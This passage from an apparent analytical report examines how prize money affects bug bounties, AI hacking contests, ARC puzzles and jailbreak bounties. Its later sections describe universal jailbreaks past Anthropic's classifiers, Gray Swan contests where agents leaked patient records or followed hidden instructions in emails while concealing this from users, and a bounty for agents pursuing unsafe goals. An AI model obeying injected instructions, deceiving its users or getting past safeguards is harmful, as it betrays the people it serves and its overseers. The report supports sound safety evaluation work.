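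OpenAI moved in the other direction. It raised its maximum bounty from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. In November 2026 the maximum rose to as much as $172,000, but only through bonuses, and the highest base payment stayed at $100,000. The increases further down the scale were probably more important. Pogorelec reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical finds more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI also introduced extra pay for high-quality reports, five levels of loyalty bonus, and short campaigns with their own bonus pools for testing new features.

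One company cut its public rewards and the other raised them, but both now pay more to people with a good record. That is a sensible response to Google's finding that a small number of productive hunters supplied much of the gain, especially when anyone with an AI tool can produce a plausible report. It also makes a single posted figure a poorer guide to what each person can earn.

### Why older elasticities may no longer hold

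The estimates from Google and HackerOne describe people deciding how to spend their time. An AI agent can search for bugs unattended, and its main cost is computing, so search effort could respond much more abruptly to changes in payouts.

Suppose it costs $300 to have an agent examine a product, with a 1% chance of a top-tier find. The search is profitable only if the reward exceeds $30,000. Doubling the reward from $10,000 to $20,000 would therefore attract nobody who cares only about money, but doubling it again to $40,000 could attract everyone with access to the agent. A study would measure zero elasticity for the first increase and a very large elasticity for the second. Human hunters' costs vary widely, so they join more gradually as rewards rise. People who use the same model at the same price have similar costs and may all start at once.

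The threshold also depends on the cost of computing. If that cost halved, a $15,000 reward would be enough, so an elasticity measured in spring might be badly out of date by autumn.

However, more searching may not make the search broader. Maillart and colleagues attributed the benefit of large crowds to the different skills that people bring. A hundred people who run the same model with similar instructions may all find the same flaw, making most of their reports duplicates.

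Companies can also run these models on their own products. Pogorelec notes that OpenAI's engineers use the company's models to find and reproduce flaws and to test repairs. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would join them and use OpenAI's models to attack its systems. If internal teams have already fixed the flaws that the models can easily find, the remaining flaws will be harder for outsiders to find than those Google's bounty hunters faced in 2024. Past bounty records can't show how much payouts affect the number of these harder flaws that outsiders find.

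Even the number of valid finds is becoming a less reliable measure of effort. A limit of four submissions restricts how much newcomers can report, whatever the reward, and a valid report may wait for review behind many worthless ones.

Wang and colleagues propose repeating their analysis now that hunters use AI. The effect of rewards would be hard to isolate using GitHub's changes. GitHub cut rewards for one group and set higher ones for another, but it also selected the second group for its past success, limited submissions from newcomers and promised faster replies to its best hunters. Any of these could change the number of finds after July 2026. A company could learn more by raising rewards for a random selection of its products and keeping the other rules the same.

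## Contests in which AI systems compete

In some newer contests, AI agents solve the tasks themselves, whereas people in bug bounties may use AI as one tool among several. Teams build or configure the agents, so the prize pays directly for elicitation. Organisers have offered between $7,500 and $29.5 million.

### Palisade's two hacking contests

In March 2025, Palisade Research and Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking exercises, held a 48-hour contest called AI vs. Humans. Its 20 challenges covered cryptography and reverse engineering, which means working out how a program behaves without its source code. CTFtime, a calendar of hacking contests, listed the challenges as very easy to medium, with the same $7,500 pool for human and AI teams. Petrov and Volkov set the difficulty by testing Palisade's own agent, React&Plan, on similar older tasks, aiming for a level at which it would solve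 about half.

A week later, Palisade added an AI track to Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger annual contest with 62 challenges and 8,129 registered human teams.

| Agent | Known preparation | AI vs. Humans (of 20) | Cyber Apocalypse (of 62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | about 500 developer hours | 19 | 20 |
| Imperturbable | 17 developer hours | 19 | did not enter |
| Claude Code, run by Palisade | off the shelf, with a prompt for hacking contests | 19 | 5 |
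| FCT | unknown | 19 | did not enter |
| Cyagent | unknown | 18 | did not enter |
| Project S1ngularity | unknown | 14 | did not enter |
| React&Plan, run by Palisade | existing agent | 14 | 2 |
| Aider, run by Palisade | unknown | did not enter | 3 |

Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) gives slightly different figures for the first contest, with five of eight AI teams solving 19 challenges. No agent solved the last one, but 19 human teams did.

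Petrov and Volkov write that the results "wildly exceeded" their expectations and credit crowdsourcing. Some of the surprise came from a low forecast, since React&Plan solved 14 challenges instead of the expected ten. Palisade's staff also matched the best outside score with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. The outside teams therefore didn't beat the organisers' own best score, although Palisade might not have tried Claude Code without a contest to enter.

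### What the $7,500 bought

The prize can't have paid for CAI's 500 hours. At $50 an hour, those hours would have cost $25,000, and *CAI* (2025) reports that finishing first among the AI teams earned $750. The robotics security company Alias Robotics had built CAI for wider use, including bug bounties, so the contest attracted a system that largely existed already.

Contest theory predicts 21 hours of work per team when six teams compete for a $7,500 pool and the winner takes all of it. Imperturbable's 17 hours are close to that, but if six teams had competed only for the $750, the same formula would give about two hours each. Most of Imperturbable's work went into adjusting prompts for existing agents, for example to stop the model from guessing the hidden string instead of solving the task.

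Palisade invited nine start-ups that sell AI hacking services, expecting them to want the publicity. None accepted, and most didn't reply. Petrov and Volkov suggest that these companies rely on existing customers or on their rankings in bug bounties. One of three invited research groups and one of two invited AI developers took part. The makers of CAI and three individuals came forward without a targeted invitation. The contest therefore failed to attract most of the specialists it targeted, and nobody knows whether $75,000 would have persuaded them to enter.

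### Why an easy contest hides the effect of money

A team with 17 hours of preparation, a team with 500 hours and an off-the-shelf product all solved 19 of 20 challenges. If a larger prize had doubled everyone's effort, the best score could have risen by only one challenge. With scores this close to the maximum, the tie doesn't show that effort is unimportant. Finishing times could still vary, and CAI ranked first among the AI teams because it captured its last flag 30 minutes before the next agent.

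Cyber Apocalypse was hard enough to separate the agents that had tied in the first contest. CAI solved four times as many challenges as Claude Code. About two thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with other machines, which Palisade's harness wasn't designed to do. CAI's makers had also upgraded their system between the two contests. The larger investment may already have made a big difference to capability at the time of the first contest, which was too easy to reveal it.

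CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges, but this was not its limit. Its makers switched it off three hours into a five-day contest, when it was in 22nd place, and it finished 859th. From the results, Petrov and Volkov estimate that AI could solve challenges that take a median participant about an hour. That estimate depends partly on how long CAI's makers chose to run it.

It is hard to say how much a longer run would have added. Anthropic reports that Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour of an invitation-only contest run by Airbnb in June 2025, and only two more over the next two days. CAI did better with extra time at the Dragos contest, which covers industrial control systems. Its score rose from 11,700 points after seven hours to 18,900 after about 20 (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, *Cybersecurity AI*, 2025).

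A contest can also be too hard to show the effect of extra effort. Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, two elite contests held in April 2025. If Claude had also scored zero with twice the effort, an organiser would have learned very little about how much effort helps.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a far richer contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. DARPA (2024) put the total prize money at $29.5 million. Teams built systems that had to find and repair security flaws in real open-source software without human help. Arizona State University (ASU) reported that seven of the 42 teams in the August 2024 semifinal advanced and received $2 million each. The top three teams in the final a year later won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

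A team with an average chance of reaching the final could expect about $333,000 from the semifinal alone. At $50 an hour, that would pay one person to work full-time for over three years.

The organisers planted 63 flaws in the final's software. They wrote most of them by hand, modelling them on past flaws, so that the AI models could not simply have memorised the answers. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the finalists' systems together did much better than the semifinalists' had:

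| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |

The organisers had planted 63 flaws, so they could tell that every system had missed the same nine. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted, 18 by DARPA's count and 25 by a later one. Nobody can say whether that was most of the real flaws or a small fraction, because the total is unknown, as it usually is in a bug bounty.

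The flaws the contest systems missed are a poor guide to what AI could do. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reran the final's challenges with an ordinary fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program altered inputs until one makes it crash. Under ideal conditions, it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The contest systems found 22 that the fuzzer couldn't, mostly because of their language models. By DARPA's count, the contest systems found 54 flaws in total, which implies that the fuzzer found two of the nine they missed.

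Individual systems missed many more of the easy flaws. Some ran out of disk space on a very large program. Others discarded valid finds because they ran each test only once and the crash appeared on the second run. The second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through the 143-hour final. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three. Even with $8.5 million at stake in the final, many failures came from unreliable engineering and are little evidence of the limits of the underlying models.

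### What the finalists spent

The seven finalists each had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models, or $945,000 across all seven. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that they spent $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. Five of the seven used less than a quarter of their language-model budget. A larger computing budget would probably have made little difference for most of them, at least with the systems they had built.

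Team Atlanta, the winner, used more of both budgets than any other team, about $103,000 in all. Trail of Bits (2025), which came second, reports spending $181 per point, or about $40,000 for its 219 points. Team Atlanta spent about 2.6 times as much for 1.8 times the score. These figures don't measure the return on extra computing, because Team Atlanta gained much of its lead after the Trail of Bits system had stopped.

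DARPA's widely quoted figure of $152 per task covers only computing. It is an average per success, which could mean proving that a flaw exists, patching it, correctly judging a bug report or linking these together. The computing for the final cost about 1% of the prize pool. If the prizes led teams to put in extra effort, they did so mainly during the two years of development, and no public figure shows how many hours the teams worked.

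Prize money also cannot explain the improvement between the semifinal and the final. The teams had another year to work and newer models to use, and DARPA loosened its limits on computing infrastructure and set different challenges.

After the final, DARPA offered the seven finalists another $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that each team could earn up to $200,000, with a limit of $10,000 per project, and that the teams had found 83 flaws by the time the programme ended in March 2026. A team needed to work on at least 20 projects to earn the maximum, so the rules rewarded a broad search over a deep one. The teams found many more flaws than they had in the final, but they had months instead of six days and worked with the software's maintainers.

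### Neurogrid and the speed of model progress

Hack The Box held a larger contest for AI agents, Neurogrid, in November 2025. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who work at Alias Robotics and sell a version of CAI, report that CAI won the $50,000 top prize. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025), an account by the fifth-placed entrant, instead describes $50,000 in AI credits for the top three teams. Credits are worth less than cash to anyone who wouldn't otherwise have bought them.

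Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* reports that 120 AI teams attempted at least one of the 36 challenges. The best AI team solved 32, and all 120 together solved 33. The best human team, in a parallel contest, solved all 36, so the three challenges that no AI team solved did have solutions. This is another contest in which the best AI score was close to the maximum.

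0ca describes how money limited the search. The entrant began with a free model, which solved eight challenges, and moved cautiously to more expensive models to avoid wasting the budget. On the last day, OpenAI's Codex solved four more challenges, including two rated hard. 0ca had not expected AI to solve hard challenges, and would now run several agents on every challenge from the start. A guaranteed payment for computing costs might have improved this entry more than a larger prize for the top three.

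CAI ran for 43 hours at Neurogrid, compared with three in each of the March contests. Its makers had already run it for 24 hours in each of two contests in between, so Neurogrid's larger prize may not explain the increase. They say they had learned that long runs were necessary for a top place.

Most Neurogrid results also depend partly on people. Hack The Box describes the AI teams as having humans in the loop, and 0ca encouraged agents to try new approaches when they gave up. A 2025 contest at CSAW, a student cybersecurity event, allowed no human involvement while the agent was running. The same agent could easily have a higher ceiling at Neurogrid than in the CSAW contest.

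Contests held even a few months apart are hard to compare because models improve in between. 0ca notes that Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 solved 20% of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, while Opus 4.5 solved 86% ten months later. This gain did not involve any change in contest prizes. In live contests, Claude's failures in April 2025 were followed by a much stronger result from OpenAI's GPT-5. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that GPT-5 finished 25th in one of that year's hardest contests, just behind the team ranked third in the world.

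By 2026, AI had also changed ordinary hacking contests. OtterSec's *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* finds that the gap between the best teams and the rest of the top ten has narrowed at every level of contest. Organisers who want to measure the effect of a prize will need harder tasks to separate the teams.

### The ARC puzzle contests

The ARC contests have posed similar problems for very different prizes since 2020, though they don't test a dangerous capability. In the original version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the system has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The first contest, on Kaggle in 2020, offered $20,000, and the best entry solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. In 2024 the pool exceeded $1 million and the best score was about 55%.

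Between the 2020 and 2024 contests, the prize increased fiftyfold and the top score on the same kind of puzzle nearly tripled. However, the winning program in 2020 used no language model, while the leaders in 2024 trained language models that had not existed four years earlier. A $1 million contest in 2020 might have produced a better search program, but entrants could not have used those models.

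The 2025 contest used a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams made 15,154 submissions, about as many as in 2024, and that the best score was 24%. Scores fell by more than half, which seems to reflect the harder puzzles more than any change in effort. People without training could solve every puzzle, so an unsolved one is certainly a miss, as with the planted flaws.

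The prizes for performance were much smaller than the advertised prize pool. ARC Prize, the contest's organiser, paid the five best-scoring teams between $5,000 and $25,000 each, for a total of $50,000, and nobody claimed the grand prize. The winners were two NVIDIA researchers who had further trained a small model. The $25,000 first prize was probably not their main reason for entering.

The contest also limits how much computing entries can use. The winning entry cost 20 cents per puzzle to run, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists contest entries separately from commercial models because they run under strict limits. A larger prize could pay for more development, but it would not let an entrant spend $20 on each puzzle. The 24% score is evidence about a ceiling for very cheap systems in 2025, but it is weak evidence of what a well-funded group could have achieved without that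 limit.

The main 2026 contest changed the test again, to ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games whose goals the agent has to discover. ARC Prize (2026) added two milestone prizes for the best open-source entries partway through the contest, and awarded the first, worth $37,500, for work up to June 30. These prizes resemble the payments for early progress that improved results in the Kaggle research, but nobody ran this contest without them for comparison.

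Scores on the new test also depend on how the testers configure a model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI got a better result for its own model with the latest version of its programming interface and two additional settings. François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, accepted general settings available to every user, but not harnesses built for the test. The prize, the models and the puzzles have changed since 2020, so the ARC scores don't form a single series.

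### Comparing the contests

The hacking contests and the 2025 ARC contest differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| Contest | Prize money | AI entrants | Known effort | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans, March 2025 | $7,500, shared with human teams | 6 teams, 7 agents | 17 and about 500 developer hours for two of the teams | 19 of 20 challenges |
| Cyber Apocalypse, March 2025 | no additional AI prize reported | 2 teams, 4 agents | best agent ran for 3 hours | 20 of 62 challenges |
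| AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–2025 | $29.5 million | 42 teams, 7 in the final | $359,000 of computing in the final | 54 of 63 planted flaws, all finalists combined |
| Neurogrid, November 2025 | $50,000, possibly in AI credits | 120 teams | winner ran for 43 hours | 32 of 36 challenges |
| ARC Prize 2025 | $50,000 for top scores, grand prize unclaimed | 1,455 teams | 15,154 submissions, 20 cents per puzzle for the winner | 24% of puzzles |

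Each result is a lower bound on what the models of the time could do with the harnesses people brought. The table can't support an estimate of elasticity with respect to the prize, even for the number of entrants. Between AI vs. Humans and Neurogrid, the prize rose less than sevenfold and the number of AI teams rose twentyfold, which implies an elasticity of 1.6. Comparing AI vs. Humans with the AI Cyber Challenge gives about 0.2, because the prize was nearly 4,000 times as large but only seven times as many teams entered. The AI Cyber Challenge required a working system for finding and repairing flaws in large programs, whereas by November 2025 anyone with a subscription to a coding agent could enter Neurogrid.

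The table better supports the narrower conclusion that the prize pool is a poor measure of effort. One team competed for a share of $7,500 after 500 hours of development, while finalists competing for millions left most of their computing budgets unused.

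## Contests in which people try to make a model misbehave

The contests between AI systems paid teams for getting a model to perform well. In other contests, people try to make a model break its own rules, usually by getting past its safeguards. A failure in these contests is mainly evidence about the safeguards, not about what the model can do.

### Anthropic's first two tests

Anthropic protects its Claude models with classifiers, separate AI programs that check conversations and block dangerous content. In 2024 it began offering money for a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a whole set of forbidden questions.

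*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first programme. Participants received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it answered. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. No report answered all ten. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a second test to the public. Its post on that test, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), says that one team found a universal jailbreak.

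| | First programme | Public test, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 405 people invited from 800 applicants | open to anyone |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Length | two months | one week |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | about 3,700 |
| Questions | 10, on four kinds of weapon | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Top reward | $15,000 per report | $20,000, for the first universal jailbreak |
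| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

The top reward was a third higher in the second test, but other changes could also explain the different results. Anthropic had changed the system between the tests. The prototype in the first programme refused about 44% of ordinary requests to Claude, which made it safer but useless as a product. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The questions were also different. An automatic grader gave people in the public test quick feedback on their answers, whereas most participants in the first programme could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more.

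It isn't clear which test offered more money. The first had no fixed pool, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 for partial successes and for surveys about working hours, or about $20 per estimated hour. For the public test, it promised $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 for the first person to clear all eight questions by any means, a total of $30,000, or about $8 per hour. Anthropic decided afterwards to pay another $25,000 to two more entrants who had cleared all eight questions, so that money can't have affected how hard anyone tried.

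Anthropic announced the prizes on the third day of the public test, and nobody cleared all eight questions until the sixth. The prizes may have attracted more skilled participants, or the early entrants may have needed five days. Daily figures for hours spent and new participants would help to separate these explanations, but Anthropic published only totals.

Anthropic usually describes the first programme as "over 3,000 hours", which makes it sound smaller than the second. That figure is near the bottom of the estimated range, and the central estimate is 4,720 hours, so the first programme probably involved more work than the second, even though only the second produced a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues based their estimate on usage logs and warn that calibrating it with participants' own reports may have made it too high. The number of participants is also uncertain. A chart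 in Anthropic's post shows 339 people passing the first question, so the published total apparently leaves out anyone who failed it.

The different outcomes could also be luck. If both systems were equally hard to break and one universal jailbreak was certain to be found in the combined 8,420 hours, there would be a 44% chance of finding it in the second test.

The payment rules probably affected the first programme's results more than the size of the top reward did. Nine of the 113 reports reached half the detail of an unprotected model on more than six questions, but none matched its full detail on more than five. Participants earned nothing extra for going beyond half. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people might have found stronger attacks with sufficient incentives. They also excluded one apparent universal jailbreak because it exploited a mistake in how Anthropic had deployed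 the system, not a weakness in the classifiers. Excluding it is reasonable for judging the classifiers, but an attacker could have used either kind of flaw.

### Higher rewards and stronger safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic raised the top reward to $25,000 for an invitation-only test of new safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). The test ended on May 18, and its participants moved on to a similar programme for Claude Opus 4. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) give results for four successive systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They count an attack as high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

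| System | Top reward | Queries | High-risk finds | Finds per million queries | Universal jailbreaks in the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet | apparently $25,000 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| 2, guarding Claude Opus 4 | apparently $25,000 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| 3, guarding Claude Opus 4 | $35,000 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| 4, guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $35,000 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

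Between the first and last systems, the top reward rose by 40% and the rate of discoveries fell by almost three quarters, most likely because Anthropic kept improving the safeguards, partly in response to what people had found. Any effect of the larger reward can't be separated from the effect of those improvements.

Systems 2 and 3 make a slightly better comparison, since they protected the same model and had almost the same rate of finds. But when Anthropic raised the reward, it also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants free access, cut the pay for less general attacks and added a bonus for more detailed answers. The rates are also based on only two and five finds. The apparent improvement in system 4 is uncertain too. At system 3's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 finds on average, with a 48% chance of one or none.

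A successful participant can spend far less time than the whole group spends to produce one success. The only high-risk find against system 4 took its discoverer 30 hours, but all participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. An attacker should expect to need about 30 hours if they resemble the person who succeeded, or about 1,736 if they resemble the average participant. Four universal jailbreaks against system 1 took an average of 27 hours by their discoverers' own accounts, and the one against system 2 took 100.

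Bounty participants made 569,000 queries to system 3, with up to $35,000 on offer, and found no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort. The system could therefore be broken even though the reward went unclaimed. The footnote doesn't give the experts' hours, pay or access, so it is unclear whether a larger reward would have led the bounty participants to the same result.

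Much less is known publicly about Anthropic's current programme, which pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. The rules in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* allow participants to disclose that the programme exists and that they take part, but they need permission to reveal almost anything else. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether anyone has claimed the full reward unless Anthropic tells them. In January 2026, Anthropic stated that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for system 4. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noted later that year that the company was still making the same claim about Claude Mythos.

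Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that the AI security firm 0DIN tried its stock of known jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 on the day it came out. Eleven worked, compared with 130 in the same kind of check on Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8. These jailbreaks need not be universal, so the count doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim about universal jailbreaks. Hall treats 11 as a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to the model before 0DIN could finish testing.

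### OpenAI's rewards

OpenAI has run similar bounties on biological risks since 2025. It began with ChatGPT agent, offering $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to clear all ten questions and $10,000 to the first team to clear them with several techniques. It kept the same prizes for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) again offered $25,000, but for only five questions and only in the desktop version of Codex.

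The same $25,000 may therefore have been easier to win in 2026. If a technique had an independent 80% chance of working on each question, it would work on all ten questions 11% of the time and on all five 33% of the time. Results on real questions are unlikely to be independent, and stronger safeguards could easily have outweighed the effect of having fewer questions. OpenAI didn't disclose in its announcements whether anyone won.

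On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme. The increase applied to a new target, GPT-5.6, and to GPT-5.5, which people had been testing since the spring and could keep testing until July 27. For 18 days, the reward for breaking GPT-5.5 was twice what it had been. This is probably the closest any of these programmes has come to changing the prize while keeping the target the same. If OpenAI released the weekly testing hours and partial successes for GPT-5.5, outsiders could compare the periods before and after the increase.

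That comparison would still be hard to interpret, because by July the participants had already tried their best ideas on GPT-5.5 and could work on GPT-5.6 for the same reward. If effort didn't increase that month, it could be because money doesn't matter or because everyone had moved to the newer model.

Testers can find a good deal without any prize when they have close access and can keep returning to the same system. From May to August 2025, the UK government's AISI repeatedly tested prototype safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, with roughly weekly meetings and versions of the systems that OpenAI had set up specially for testing. OpenAI reports that AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, though some of these may have described lesser problems than a universal jailbreak.

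### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public contests on a platform called the Arena, where people attack many companies' models at once. In March and April 2025 it held a month-long contest with a prize pool of $171,800. Entrants tried to make AI agents break their operators' rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. They got every model to commit every type of forbidden behaviour, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025).

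A later contest offered $40,000 over three weeks and focused on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, the agent also had to leave its user unaware that anything had gone wrong. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports successful attacks on all 13 models. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

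| | Spring 2025 | Later contest |
|---|---|---|
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money per participant | about $86 | $86 |
| Attempts per prize dollar | 10.5 | 6.8 |
| Successes per prize dollar | 0.36 | 0.22 |

The larger prize pool was 4.3 times the size of the smaller one and attracted about 4.3 times as many people, so prize money per participant was about the same. This implies that participation has an elasticity of 1 with respect to prize money. There were 6.6 times as many attempts and 7.2 times as many successes, so their elasticities would be about 1.3. Someone could conclude that doubling the prize more than doubles the number of successes.

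The difference in successes between the two contests can't be attributed to prize size. The larger contest lasted longer, had more models to attack, and let participants talk directly to the agent. The smaller one used newer models, required attacks through outside content, and usually required concealment. Its organisers also excluded an opening round and removed exact duplicates before counting. Any of these differences could change the number of successes, and two contests are too few to adjust for them.

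The number of successes per dollar of prize money doesn't show the price of a success either, because in spring 2025 the organisers divided the money among the people who broke models most often, fastest or first. A participant who had already secured a place on a leaderboard could add another hundred successes without Gray Swan paying more, and someone who narrowly missed a prize may have made thousands of unpaid attempts.

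The success rates are easy to misread because they depend on what is counted. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded in the first contest and 3.2% in the second. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an overall rate of 12.7% for the first contest because it divides by user sessions instead of attempts. Comparing 12.7% with 3.2% would wrongly suggest that the agents had become four times as hard to fool. In the second contest, participants could try an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and 12.8% of submitted attacks succeeded.

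### Why successes kept pace with attempts

Dziemian and colleagues found that, for every model in the later contest, the number of successful attacks rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. In HackerOne bug bounties, by contrast, finds became rarer as a programme aged, but companies there normally fix each reported flaw, whereas Gray Swan left the models unchanged. Participants could also adapt a working attack to other models and scenarios. The organisers removed only exact copies aimed at the same model and scenario, so a slightly reworded attack counted again.

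The straight line therefore doesn't mean people kept discovering new weaknesses at a constant rate. For some models the line became steeper between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone found an effective approach and reused it. In a sample of 2,679 successful attacks, the largest group of near-identical attacks had 63 members and worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

A capability ceiling depends much more on whether any attempt succeeds than on how many do. At a success rate of 8.5%, an attacker needs about 12 attempts on average to succeed against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Thousands of further successes make the estimate of this rate more precise but don't necessarily reveal anything more dangerous.

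The number of scenarios in which a model failed is a better guide to how far the attackers got. Participants made Gemini 2.5 Pro fail in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, but Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13. Opus received about 12,000 attempts and failed in 0.5% of them, or roughly 60. If those failures had been spread randomly across the scenarios, only about seven scenarios would have had none, but 24 had none. Some scenarios were evidently much harder than others, or attracted far fewer attempts. More work of the same kind might have produced more failures without producing any in the remaining 24 scenarios.

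Dziemian and colleagues write that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. The four families of widely applicable attacks that worked in the most scenarios each came from a single person. If one of these people had not entered, the contest would have had 463 entrants instead of 464, but the organisers might have missed a weakness common to several companies' models.

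The most useful attacks were those that had worked on the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5. They succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A leaderboard based on total successes encourages participants to collect easy ones, so a contest meant to find a ceiling should probably pay much more for a first success against a difficult target. The spring 2025 contest included prizes for first successes, but they were only part of the pool.

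### A smaller pool of capable people

In October 2026 Gray Swan opened its largest contest so far, with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. If it attracted one person for every $86, as the two earlier contests did, it would have about 3,500 participants, but there are reasons to doubt that this rate still holds.

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief executive, told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that fewer people are now both able and willing to red-team AI models. When the Arena opened in September 2024, most of the targets were chatbots. Entrants could break some models within minutes, and clever entrants could usually break the best-defended ones within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Testing an agent now takes considerably more technical skill, and the models are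 harder to fool.

The size of the community doesn't show this change. About 15,000 people had joined its online chat group, and Fredrikson reports the number hasn't fallen, though only because the company has worked hard to keep members interested. This is one executive's impression, and Gray Swan benefits if AI companies believe good testers are scarce, since it sells access to them. But the impression fits the later contest, where a few people supplied much of what was most useful.

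If capable people are scarce, a much larger prize can't quickly increase their number unless newcomers learn the skills. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience, and the new Arena offers beginners' challenges and training certificates. Spending part of a prize pool on training could improve a contest held a year later more than adding the same sum to the top prize would.

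A comparison across years would also have to adjust for the availability of skilled participants. The $300,000 pool is 1.7 times the one from spring 2025, yet it could buy fewer hours of work from people able to break a current model. Gray Swan also runs private contests, some of them with unprotected models, for vetted people who sign non-disclosure agreements. The public can't count the work done in these contests, which may include the strongest participants' best work.

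### Judging standards in the Misalignment Bounty

In August and September 2025, Palisade Research ran a bounty for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals, ideally without anyone pushing them to do so. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports 295 submissions and nine awards: one of $1,000, three of $500 and five of $250. The awards totaled $3,750, or about $13 per submission.

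Nine of the 295 submissions won awards, but this doesn't show that the models rarely misbehaved. Several of the judges' eight criteria had little to do with how frequent or serious the misbehavior was. A good submission had to be new, plausible, easy to explain in two or three sentences and likely to spread widely online. A serious example that resembled a known case, or that only a specialist could understand, would have scored poorly.

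With eight criteria, a small change in the standard can greatly change how many submissions qualify. Suppose each criterion independently excluded 35% of submissions. About 3% would then meet all eight, or nine out of 295. Dropping one criterion would raise the number to 14 or 15, even if contestants put in the same effort. The real judges chose the most compelling cases and did not apply a fixed pass mark, so these figures are only an illustration.

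A larger prize could have brought in more submissions or better ones, but the number of awards would still have depended on how many the judges found compelling. The count of nine winners also doesn't measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because contributors could keep refining a scenario until the agent did something that met the criteria. Turtayev and colleagues didn't vary the prompts to see which details had caused the behaviour, but they published the 295 submissions, so other researchers can apply a different standard and see how much the count changes.

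## Tests in which the spending is measured directly

Contest organisers usually have to guess how much work went into a result. An evaluator can instead run the AI system under a known budget and record the hours, dollars and tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) it uses. A failure then means that this model, in this harness, did not succeed within that budget. This claim is narrower than the one an unclaimed prize seems to support, but it is much easier to interpret.

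### A hardened network for $168

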